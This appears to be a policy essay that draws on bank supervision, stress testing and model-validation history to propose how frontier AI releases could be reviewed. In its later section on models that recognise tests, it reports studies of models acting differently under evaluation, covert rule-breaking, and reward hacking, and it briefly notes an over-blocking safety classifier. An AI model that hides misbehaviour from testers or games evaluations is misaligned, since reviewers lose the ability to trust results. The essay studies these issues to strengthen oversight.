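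AI developers would have even more reason to want confidentiality, because their files would contain trade secrets and methods for defeating safeguards. But a reviewer could keep those secret and still publish its conclusion, the standard it applied and its main reasons.

### When examiners become too close

An examiner who works beside the same managers for years may come to see the bank's problems as the managers do. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and hesitated to speak up, even to their own superiors.

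Outsiders got a rare view of the problem in 2014, when journalists published excerpts from meetings secretly recorded by Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. The Fed had dismissed her in 2012. In one recording, after a meeting about a deal that had troubled the examiners, a colleague worried about discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The New York Fed denied that it had punished Segarra for being tough, and a federal court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

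The colleague had reason to worry, because examiners depend on the bank for information, and a bank that regrets being open may share less. This pressure is therefore hard to remove by hiring people of stronger character. Supervisors instead rotate lead examiners to other banks, typically after about five years. Federal law also makes a senior examiner wait a year before taking a job at a bank he or she recently supervised.

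Both rules would have greater drawbacks in AI. A bank's business changes slowly enough for a new lead examiner to catch up, but an AI examiner reassigned to another developer has to learn unfamiliar models and safeguards while both keep changing. A year's ban from the industry is also long in a field that moves this fast, so it might deter the best candidates from becoming examiners. Comparison teams look like the better protection, because they bring in people who have no relationship with the developer to preserve.

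### Model validation, and why generative AI fell outside it

Banks have long checked models before using them. From 2011 until April 2026, the main American guidance on this was a letter known as SR 11-7. It called for checks on whether a model's theory and data made sense, whether the model kept working as conditions changed, and whether its predictions matched what happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of car loans would default in a year and 4 per cent did, the bank had to find out why.

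SR 11-7 called the aim "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who could find a model's faults and get them fixed. These reviewers needed a reason to be critical, the skill to understand the model, and enough influence that the bank would act on their findings. Reviewers of frontier AI models would need the same.

These checks suit generative AI poorly. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net article, reports that most banks introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant without validating it, by classing it as a productivity tool rather than a model. The head of AI at one large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model" (a general-purpose model on which others build products). But at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such tools by default.

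On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post by an employee of the software vendor Tetrate, quotes the regulators' explanation that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators promised to ask the industry how banks use them. Laws such as those on fair lending still apply when a bank uses generative AI.

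Bank regulators concluded that their existing method did not fit these models and that they needed to learn more before writing another. This does not imply that they think the models are safe or that nobody can judge them. According to the Risk.net article, SR 11-7 also began with a period of learning, in which supervisors let banks develop their own practice before turning it into guidance. FINOS also quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who wanted AI decisions to be "explainable, and replicable", among other things, and doubted that current systems met this standard.

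Still, the exclusion weakens any proposal to put bank regulators in charge of AI releases on the grounds that they have experience with models. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, argues that banks should validate generative AI but concedes that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense. Sharma relies heavily on controls around the model, such as a human who checks its output and a library of approved prompts. A bank can impose those controls on its own staff, but a developer that releases a model to the public cannot control what people ask it or what they do with the answers. A release review therefore has to judge the model itself, which is the part banks find hardest to validate.

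The release reviewer's question is easier in one respect. A bank needs to know whether a model answers correctly across all the work it does, while a release reviewer mainly needs to know whether the model can do certain dangerous things and whether the safeguards would stop it. Answers that vary from run to run are a nuisance for a bank, but a reviewer can run the same hacking task 100 times and count the successes.

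### What an AI file would hold

An equivalent file for an AI release would need six parts, most of which have a counterpart in what banks submitted.

| Part of the file | What it should contain | Nearest banking counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | What the model can do on dangerous tasks with its safeguards off | Projected losses |
| Elicitation record | How hard testers tried to draw out those abilities | Severity of the stress scenario |
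| Safeguard tests | Who attacked the safeguards, for how long, and what got through | Capital available to absorb losses |
| Security | Who could steal the weights, and how the developer would notice | Internal controls |
| Incidents | Misuse, leaks and unexpected behaviour, including in internal use | Unresolved supervisory findings |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports release, and what would disprove it | The capital plan |

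The elicitation record is easy to overlook, but a low score means little without it. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it a poor prompt, no tools and only one attempt. The file should therefore state what tools the model had, how much computing power it could use per task, how many attempts it made, and whether testers trained it further for the task. A developer that tests its model half-heartedly makes the same mistake as a bank that designs a stress scenario too mild to strain it.

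Safeguard tests need a written definition of failure before they begin. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but officials treated Amazon's narrower one as serious enough to block the model. Anthropic had reported accurately on the question it asked, but nobody had agreed in public whether a narrow jailbreak counted as failure. If the two sides had settled this in a file beforehand, they would have had less to argue about on the afternoon of 12 June.

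The argument turns test results into a case for release. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts to get help with an attack. A determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

Suppose the developer also suspends any account after five such attempts. An attacker with one account has about a 5 per cent chance of success and would need 60 accounts to get back to 95 per cent. The safety of the release then depends less on the safeguard than on how hard it is to open 60 accounts without the developer noticing, so the file needs evidence about that. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that attempts are independent, when in practice an attacker learns from failures and shares what works. A good argument would state such assumptions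 so that a reviewer can challenge them.

### What developers publish now

Developers have published a good deal, much of it about what they intend to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Shared elements include capability thresholds at which a model would need new protections, measures against theft of the weights, and limits on how people can use a deployed model. These policies resemble a bank's written capital policy. They describe what the company will do when a model becomes dangerous, so a reviewer would still need to check whether it did so for the model in question.

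Developers also publish test results with many new models, usually in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors those in internal use, protects against misuse after release, and discloses incidents. Covering internal use is valuable because a file that begins at the product launch can leave out months of experience with the model.

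The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law, would make some of this compulsory. Developers would have to publish a model's intended uses and restrictions, their risk assessments and the steps they took to reduce the risks, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office. They could redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They would also have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department's testing centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

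Redaction is reasonable in a public report, but an examiner needs the full version, which outside assessors seldom get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best current third-party assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It also argues that audits should examine the model and the whole organisation, including information security, internal deployment and how the company makes safety decisions. The paper proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes. This would be much more informative than a statement that outsiders "tested" a model, which could mean an afternoon with the public version or months with the company's records.

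### Who could examine the file

Several bodies could do the work, and each lacks something important.

| Examiner | Access | Skill | Independence | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing centre | By agreement with developers | Tests models from several developers | Inside the Commerce Department, with informal ties to the White House | Public |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | Tests models from several developers | Part of the British government | Public |
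| Resident federal examiners | Full, to facilities and models | Depends on whom the government can hire | Federal employees who work beside one developer | Public, perhaps on a special scale |
| Auditors under Illinois law | Needs non-public records to be useful | Varies by firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Private |
| Industry self-regulatory body | Through its members | Could hire from its members | Weak without government oversight | Could match the industry |

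The American centre already has some of the access it would need because of promises Anthropic made after the June shutdown. That access would be more secure if the centre had a right to it, especially when the developer dislikes the result.

The independence of the centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is now in doubt as well. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, says its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Federal Reserve governors, by comparison, serve terms of up to 14 years, partly so that they can make unpopular decisions. Officials at a testing centre that answers to the White House may find it awkward to clear a company the president has criticised, or to fault one the president favours.

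Britain's AI Security Institute does not face that pressure. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so it has relevant experience, and its agreement or disagreement with the American centre would be useful evidence. But it has no power over an American release and depends on developers for access, so it would work better as a second opinion than as the deciding body.

The executive order of June 2026 lets the director of the NSA both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their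 contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. The extra step would take time, and the centres would be less independent of the government than of developers because they would still depend on the Defense Department for funding.

### Putting examiners inside the developers

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from late 2026 that lists no author or sponsor, is the closest copy of bank supervision. It calls for independent federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, citing the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. They would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

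That boundary is sensible but hard to maintain. Releasing a model in March rather than May is a business decision, but also the one an examiner with safety concerns would most want to influence. Bank supervisors have a similar problem with dividends, which affect both shareholders and the bank's safety.

The proposal would at least give examiners something to measure against. Government laboratories and security agencies would publish a common scale of hazards, with safeguards for each level, within six months. Without a common scale, an examiner at Anthropic and another at OpenAI could both follow their instructions and still reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

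Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a related proposal in Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

Neither plan for residents covers capture in much detail. The advocacy group ARI offers a better design in a hypothetical example, in which a developer called Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. By then, the resident examiners at Unicorn have known about the model for months. A separate team of specialists then comes from a national laboratory to test the model. Each specialist covers one kind of risk, such as hacking or biological weapons, at every developer. The laboratory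 has special authority over hiring and pay.

The Federal Reserve divided work between resident staff and visiting specialists in much the same way. The residents know where to look, and the visitors know how the model compares with its competitors. The visitors also have less to lose by giving an unwelcome answer. Special pay would help recruit them, though the government would be competing with companies that can offer shares as well as salaries.

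### Auditors and self-regulation

Private auditors could be in place sooner. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The six companies in the White House Accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), but the accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

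The deadline falls three months after the accord, which leaves little time to agree on what an audit should involve. Companies can sign contracts by the end of December, but the first audits may mainly reflect each auditor's own definition of an audit.

A yearly audit also has a different purpose from a release review. An auditor can establish whether a developer follows its own procedures, keeps its weights secure and records incidents honestly, but cannot clear a model that the developer finishes four months later. Audits could still support release reviews, as the Federal Reserve's examinations during the year supplied much of the evidence for its decision on each plan. If an auditor had recently confirmed that a developer's test records were reliable, a release reviewer could spend less time checking them and more on the new model.

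The harder problem is that an auditor that relies on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can choose its auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. Under the draft described by Rep. Trahan's office, the government's testing centre would license the auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but it does not remove the incentive to please a client. A regulator could choose each developer's auditor and collect the audit fees from the developer.

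Self-regulation would give the industry an even larger role. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the White House's plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could pay market salaries and hire people who had recently built frontier models. It would recruit more easily than a government agency, and would probably update its tests more easily too.

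The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers and charges them for doing so, is a well-known example in finance. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single broker is likely to dominate it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. A body founded by six AI developers would be judging its own founders, and each would have a reason to be lenient because the others would soon be judging its model. A government agency would need to oversee the body and have enough expertise to recognize when members had been too lenient with one another, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

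## Keeping the test from being gamed

Even a skilled examiner with a complete file can reach the wrong answer if the firm has shaped its evidence to suit the test. Banks have good reason to do this because a better result frees capital to lend or pay out. Gaming means improving the result without reducing the risk the test should measure, and it does not require lying. A bank can let its risk estimates drift downwards, switch to a model that shows less risk, arrange its business around a test it knows in advance, or look safer for the few weeks that count. It can also split one large model change into several small ones, which the European rules forbid.

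### Low estimates from approved models

When Germany introduced the Basel II capital rules in 2007, banks could start using internal models to set the capital they held against business loans. The most important input was each borrower's probability of default within the next year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines banks' estimates of this probability using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones used internal models.

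A bank's estimates can turn out too low simply because the economy did worse than anyone expected. To rule this out, the researchers compared different banks' estimates of the same thing for the same company in the same year. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time over several years, so a company could have one loan from a bank whose estimate already determined the bank's capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet. The estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower when it determined the requirement, which reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

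Losses and interest rates on these loans were at least as high as on the others, so the banks seem to have known about risk that their reported estimates left out. The understatement was also greatest where it saved the most capital. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital needed for the loans under internal models by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

Supervisors had examined and approved all of these models. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and had to begin with models that performed well. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules. The problem was worse among new loans. By 2009, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.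 Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A reviewer who approves a developer's test method therefore cannot assume that the method will stay accurate once releases depend on it.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied 14,870 loans that several banks had made jointly, so different banks estimated the risk of the same loan at the same time. Among the 15 banks that reported estimates, those with less capital reported lower risk. Estimates of a loan's probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty. They calculated that this could change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33 per cent, although slides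 on the paper put the possible reduction at up to 20 per cent.

Plosser and Santos's results suggest that banks with little capital were not simply more optimistic. The pattern remained when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for borrowers about whom outsiders knew less. These banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which would be odd if the banks sincerely believed their estimates. One weakness is that some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital, so they had less motive to report low numbers than the German banks did.

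### JPMorgan's new model

Value-at-risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a day, leaving out the very worst days. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. In January 2012, the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013). The bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month it introduced a new model, and the office's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million overnight.

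The traders kept buying. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year, and it eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Error and motive are hard to separate here. JPMorgan's own investigation found that staff had copied data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of the intended average. The formula error probably halved the volatility used in the calculation. Someone would soon have looked for an error that deepened the breach, but people had little reason to look for one that ended it. The OCC received notice of the breaches and the coming model change but did not challenge them at the time.

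A reviewer can guard against this by asking for results from both the old and new methods whenever a firm changes its measurement, and by being most suspicious if the old method showed a breach. If an AI developer replaces a hacking test just as its new model nears the threshold, the developer should have to run the old test as well and explain any difference in the results.

### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

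Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies created by Congress, buy and guarantee American home loans. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set their capital through a stress test that anyone with the data could reproduce. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box," and the agency published every equation and parameter.

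OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was in force for 24 quarters from 2002, and both companies reported more than enough capital in every one. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the part of the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had based its forecasts on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times the forecast.

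The researchers then calculated what the same test would have shown if OFHEO had kept its model up to date. The law already required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45 per cent of the loans they guaranteed, so the test added protection only when it projected losses above that level.

| Version of the model | Projected loss when the government took over | First quarter with losses above 0.45 per cent |
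|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51 per cent | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7 per cent | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added data such as credit scores and unemployment | 3.7 per cent | Second quarter of 2007 |

The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for ten quarters and then fall 11 per cent from their peak. They actually fell 18 per cent.

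Frame and colleagues mainly show that the test was out of date, although commentators often cite this episode as a case of gaming. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, for instance, uses it to argue that gaming is the norm. Frame and colleagues argue that publication would have let the companies take risks the model did not capture, but they do not show that the companies deliberately did so. Publication did make the test harder to repair, because any important change needed public notice and comment. OFHEO would also have had to impose the change on two companies with far more influence in Congress than it had.

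Some evidence suggests that banks tuned their holdings to the Federal Reserve's test. According to a press report quoted in Better Markets' *While examining bank balance sheets during recent stress tests*, officials found "too many assets that would have performed very well in 2008", such as insurance against defaults on mortgage bonds, and concluded that banks held these assets to make profits in the test. This account of officials' suspicions is much weaker evidence than the two studies of loan estimates.

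### Looking safer on the test date

A bank can also sell risky assets before a test and buy them back afterwards, which regulators call window-dressing. *Gaming the test?*, by Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, looks for this by comparing banks in the EU-wide stress tests of 2021 and 2023 with similar banks outside them, before and after each test. Subtracting the change at the untested banks removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general fall in lending. The study found that banks adjusted their portfolios strategically before the tests, and that lower-ranked lenders moved risky assets, according to Central Banking's *ECB study finds banks window-dressing before stress tests*.

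An earlier study found that German banks cut their holdings of risky securities after the European Central Bank announced its 2014 review of their assets, and began rebuilding those holdings once the review was over, according to MLex's *German banks in 2014 European Central Bank review engaged in 'window dressing'*. The rebuilding matters because the review would have achieved one of its purposes if the banks had stayed safer.

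*In stress-test window-dressing, timing is everything* describes a May 2018 memo that a whistleblower sent to Risk.net about a US bank's proposal to swap assets temporarily with a European bank. Staff at the European bank noted that both could benefit because their stress tests fell at different times of year. The memo does not establish that the swap took place. To protect part of its test from gaming, the Federal Reserve applies the sudden market shock to trading positions that banks held on a date it reveals only when it publishes the scenarios, usually after that date has passed.

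### Reopening approved models

By 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) supervised banks that used internal models, most of which national authorities had approved before it took over. It spent about five years checking these models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* project report (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings. The banks could keep using their models if they fixed the problems. The review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent, which means about €22 billion more capital at a minimum total capital ratio of 8 per cent.

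The increase does not directly measure gaming. If banks had made only innocent mistakes, corrections might be expected to lower the total in some cases and raise it in others. But supervisors also required extra caution where data were poor, which raises the total even if a bank acted in good faith. The evidence more strongly supports the conclusion that initial approval had left many faults in place, and that supervisors found them by going back with a common method and comparing banks.

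An AI reviewer would have to re-examine models much sooner. Developers release many generations of AI models in five years, and they would have withdrawn most of them before a review on TRIM's timetable ended.

### How much of the test to keep secret

OFHEO's experience suggests keeping a test secret, but banks that cannot predict their results may avoid useful business. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses whether to keep the test secret, using a mathematical model in which a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows better than the regulator how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, but it wants to take more risk than is good for society. The regulator's model sometimes misjudges assets.

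If the regulator publishes its model, the bank can look for assets whose risk the model underestimates. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) calls this a "green light" to invest, even when the bank knows the asset is harmful. If the regulator keeps its model secret, the bank risks failing the test over a sound asset.

Suppose holding a risky asset earns a bank $10 million if the bank passes the test and loses it $30 million if the bank fails. The bank does not know how the test will treat the asset.

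| Asset | Chance of failing | Expected gain, $ million | Does the bank buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 per cent | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 30 = −26 | No |
| Useful | 30 per cent | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 | No |
| Harmful, easier test | 80 per cent | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22 | No |
| Useful, easier test | 20 per cent | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | Yes |

When the test is secret, the bank avoids both the harmful asset and the useful one. Making the secret test slightly easier leads the bank to buy the useful asset while still avoiding the harmful one, and Leitner and Williams show that this can also work in their model. If the regulator instead published the original test, the bank would buy the one harmful asset in ten that the test wrongly passes.

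They also find that some disclosure may still be best, for instance when banks have a strong appetite for risk. In the example, if passing with the harmful asset were worth $300 million, the bank's expected gain under the original secret test would be 0.1 × 300 − 0.9 × 30, or $3 million, and it would gamble on every such asset. Publishing the test would at least stop it from buying the nine in ten that were sure to fail.

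AI developers might respond to a secret test in the same ways. A cautious developer could hold back a useful model or make its safeguards block too many harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did after the June shutdown. A developer with much to gain from being first might submit its model and hope it passes.

On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio over the secrecy of its stress test. Since 2020 the test had directly determined a capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. The plaintiffs argued that the law therefore required the Federal Reserve to publish its models and scenarios and invite comments before using them. They did not ask the court to end stress testing. The day before the suit, the Federal Reserve had announced,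 citing changes in the law, that it would seek comments on its models.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish full documentation of the models and to invite comments on each year's scenarios and on important model changes before making them. Barr, who had previously led its supervision, voted against the proposals and warned that they would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed finalized that year's scenarios but kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, so that the next buffers could be based on models revised after public comment.

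The banks have a fair point that a secret calculation should not decide how much capital the law requires them to hold. But a duty to consult on model changes helped keep OFHEO's test from being updated. The Federal Reserve could avoid the same result by consulting on changes in method but updating the data every year without consultation.

The classified US benchmark for AI models is at the secret end of this range. A reviewer could instead publish a test's task types, pass mark and scoring rules, and keep only the individual tasks secret. Developers would then know what they had to make safe but couldn't train for the exact tasks.

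### Testing too little

A developer needs high scores to advertise a model but low scores on dangerous tasks to get permission to release it, and the easiest way to get low scores is to put little effort into the tests. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to assess its latest models, when they previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

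The same article reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical" and that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both claims could be true, but a reviewer who receives only the results cannot check either. A small change in training can affect how a model responds to a dangerous request.

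Choosing which results to report can mislead just as much. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer could do the same in a safety review by running many tests and submitting only the safest-looking result. To prevent this, the rules could require developers to register each test beforehand and report every run.

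### Models that recognise a test

In all the banking cases, people did the gaming. A mortgage does not become safer when a supervisor examines it, but an AI model can respond to signs that someone is testing it, even if its developer is honest and wants an accurate result.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. The models tested are now well behind the best.

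Schoen and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of test cases before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, though the experiment does not show how much.

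Anthropic reported something similar in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). In about 13 per cent of conversations in an automated audit, the model's outputs included remarks that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded that models now distinguished tests from real use more often, and that this made testing before release less reliable.

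Models also cheat, getting good scores without doing the work as intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of software tasks but in about 30 per cent on a smaller set of AI research tasks. A reviewer who used only the first set would have thought the problem minor.

METR's figures measure cheating on tasks, which is different from behaving well only for a safety reviewer. A model with a low cheating rate may be more honest, or it may be better at noticing that the scenario is artificial.

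### Which banking remedies carry over

Withholding test questions keeps developers from training on them. The questions are harder to keep secret than the date of a market shock, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can see them as the examiner asks them. The examiner therefore needs either a copy of the model in a secure facility or enough spare questions to discard used ones. Even fresh questions do not help if a model recognises the general style of a test. Tasks taken from real use, with private details removed, would be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

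Running its own tests is the examiner's best protection against half-hearted testing by the developer. But the examiner still depends on the developer to supply the model, just as the Federal Reserve's models depended on data from the banks. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that the version tested is the version released. For a model sold as a service, the examiner could also repeat some tests on the live product without warning, which would reveal safeguards that the developer had strengthened only for the review.

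Comparison across firms needs more care. Plosser and Santos could detect bias because several banks had judged the same borrower. Two AI models may really differ in hacking skill, so a low score is not suspicious in itself. A closer equivalent is for the developer and an outside team to test the same model separately. If the developer's scores were consistently lower than the outside team's across several models, the reviewer would have good reason to discount the developer's scores.

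Banks also check their risk models against later events. Under the Basel rules, a bank compares its value-at-risk with its actual results over 250 trading days. If the model is right, losses should exceed a 99 per cent value-at-risk on two or three of those days. After ten or more such days, supervisors presume that the model is wrong and raise the bank's capital requirement. An AI developer could likewise record predictions before release, such as how long a skilled attacker would need to defeat the safeguards, and compare them with what happens.

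But serious AI incidents are too rare to give a reviewer 250 useful observations a year, and some would be impossible to undo. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves formally that, for AI systems that act on their own, no amount of detection can replace prevention if reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action. Later checks can therefore improve the decision on the next model, but they cannot correct a mistaken release.

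All of these remedies work less well when the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. The examiner will see misbehaviour in 0.5 per cent of runs, a tenth of the true rate. Running the test 100,000 times instead of 1,000 will make that figure more precise but no closer to the true rate. An outside team will get the same result as the developer, so their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Penalties do not help much either, because they fall on managers who may have reported everything honestly.

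Reviewers can still rely on some results. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test, so only failures are ambiguous. Some safeguards also work outside the model, such as separate classifiers, account limits and protection against theft of the weights. These are less likely to behave differently when tested, so an examiner can test them much as supervisors test a bank's capital. A developer's case for release is therefore stronger if it does not depend on the model behaving as well in use as it did in the tests.

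## Setting deadlines, the meaning of silence and the right of appeal

Hidden questions, outside testers and repeat runs of an old method make a review harder to game, but they take time, and the firm has to wait. Bank regulators have differed on whether to limit this wait. The Federal Reserve had to decide on each capital plan by a fixed date. The FDIC set itself no deadline when it asked banks to pause their crypto-asset plans in 2022 and 2023, and some banks still had no answer by August 2023.

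A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it, and a firm that disagrees with the decision needs a way to appeal it.

### How long banks waited for model approvals

A bank in the European Union needs permission to make a material change to an internal model. When supervisors from several countries must decide together, EU law requires them to try to agree within six months of receiving a complete application. If they have not agreed by then, the lead supervisor decides alone, so the bank still has to wait for an answer.

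In practice banks often waited much longer, with lead times of 12 to 18 months or more, according to Thiele in *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*, a blog post for a consultancy that advises banks on such changes. In the meantime, a bank often had to run its old and new models side by side, according to a Reuters report carried by Zawya. It also had to keep setting its capital with a model it had already decided to replace.

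The ECB has since changed its procedure so that, from 1 October 2026, a bank can introduce most material changes to its internal models shortly after submitting a complete application, if its own control staff credibly confirm that the new model meets the rules. The ECB can still make a bank wait in sensitive cases. It made 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' requests triggered more than 90 per cent of them (ECB, 2026). It now wants to choose its investigations by risk instead.

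The ECB limits how much a bank can gain from a changed model before the model has been inspected. The bank can use the model at once, but its risk weights cannot fall below 98 per cent of their current level until the ECB has inspected it. In the earlier example, a bank's revision would lower a portfolio's risk-weighted assets from €10 billion to €8.2 billion. Before the inspection, the bank could count a fall only to €9.8 billion, which would reduce its required capital by €16 million rather than €144 million.

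American regulators required a trial period instead. Under rules that took effect in April 2008, the largest banks had to qualify before using advanced internal models to set their capital. The *Interagency Statement* (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, 2008) describes the steps. A bank's board approved a plan, and the bank then began a "parallel run", in which it calculated its capital under both the old and new rules while the old rules still set its requirement. The run had to last at least four consecutive quarters, and a dissatisfied supervisor could refuse to count a quarter.

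After that came three periods of at least a year each, during which the bank's requirement could fall no lower than 95, then 90, then 85 per cent of the old one. A bank therefore needed at least four years to get from the start of the parallel run to unrestricted use. The largest banks had to plan to finish the parallel run by April 2011, unless their supervisor gave them longer.

None of the first group came close. On 21 February 2014, almost six years after the rules took effect, regulators cleared eight holding companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, to begin using the advanced approaches framework (Federal Reserve and OCC, *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework*, 2014). The Federal Reserve (2015) announced that Bank of America had finished on 3 September 2015, a year and a half after the others. Bank of America (2015) said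 it had modified its internal models.

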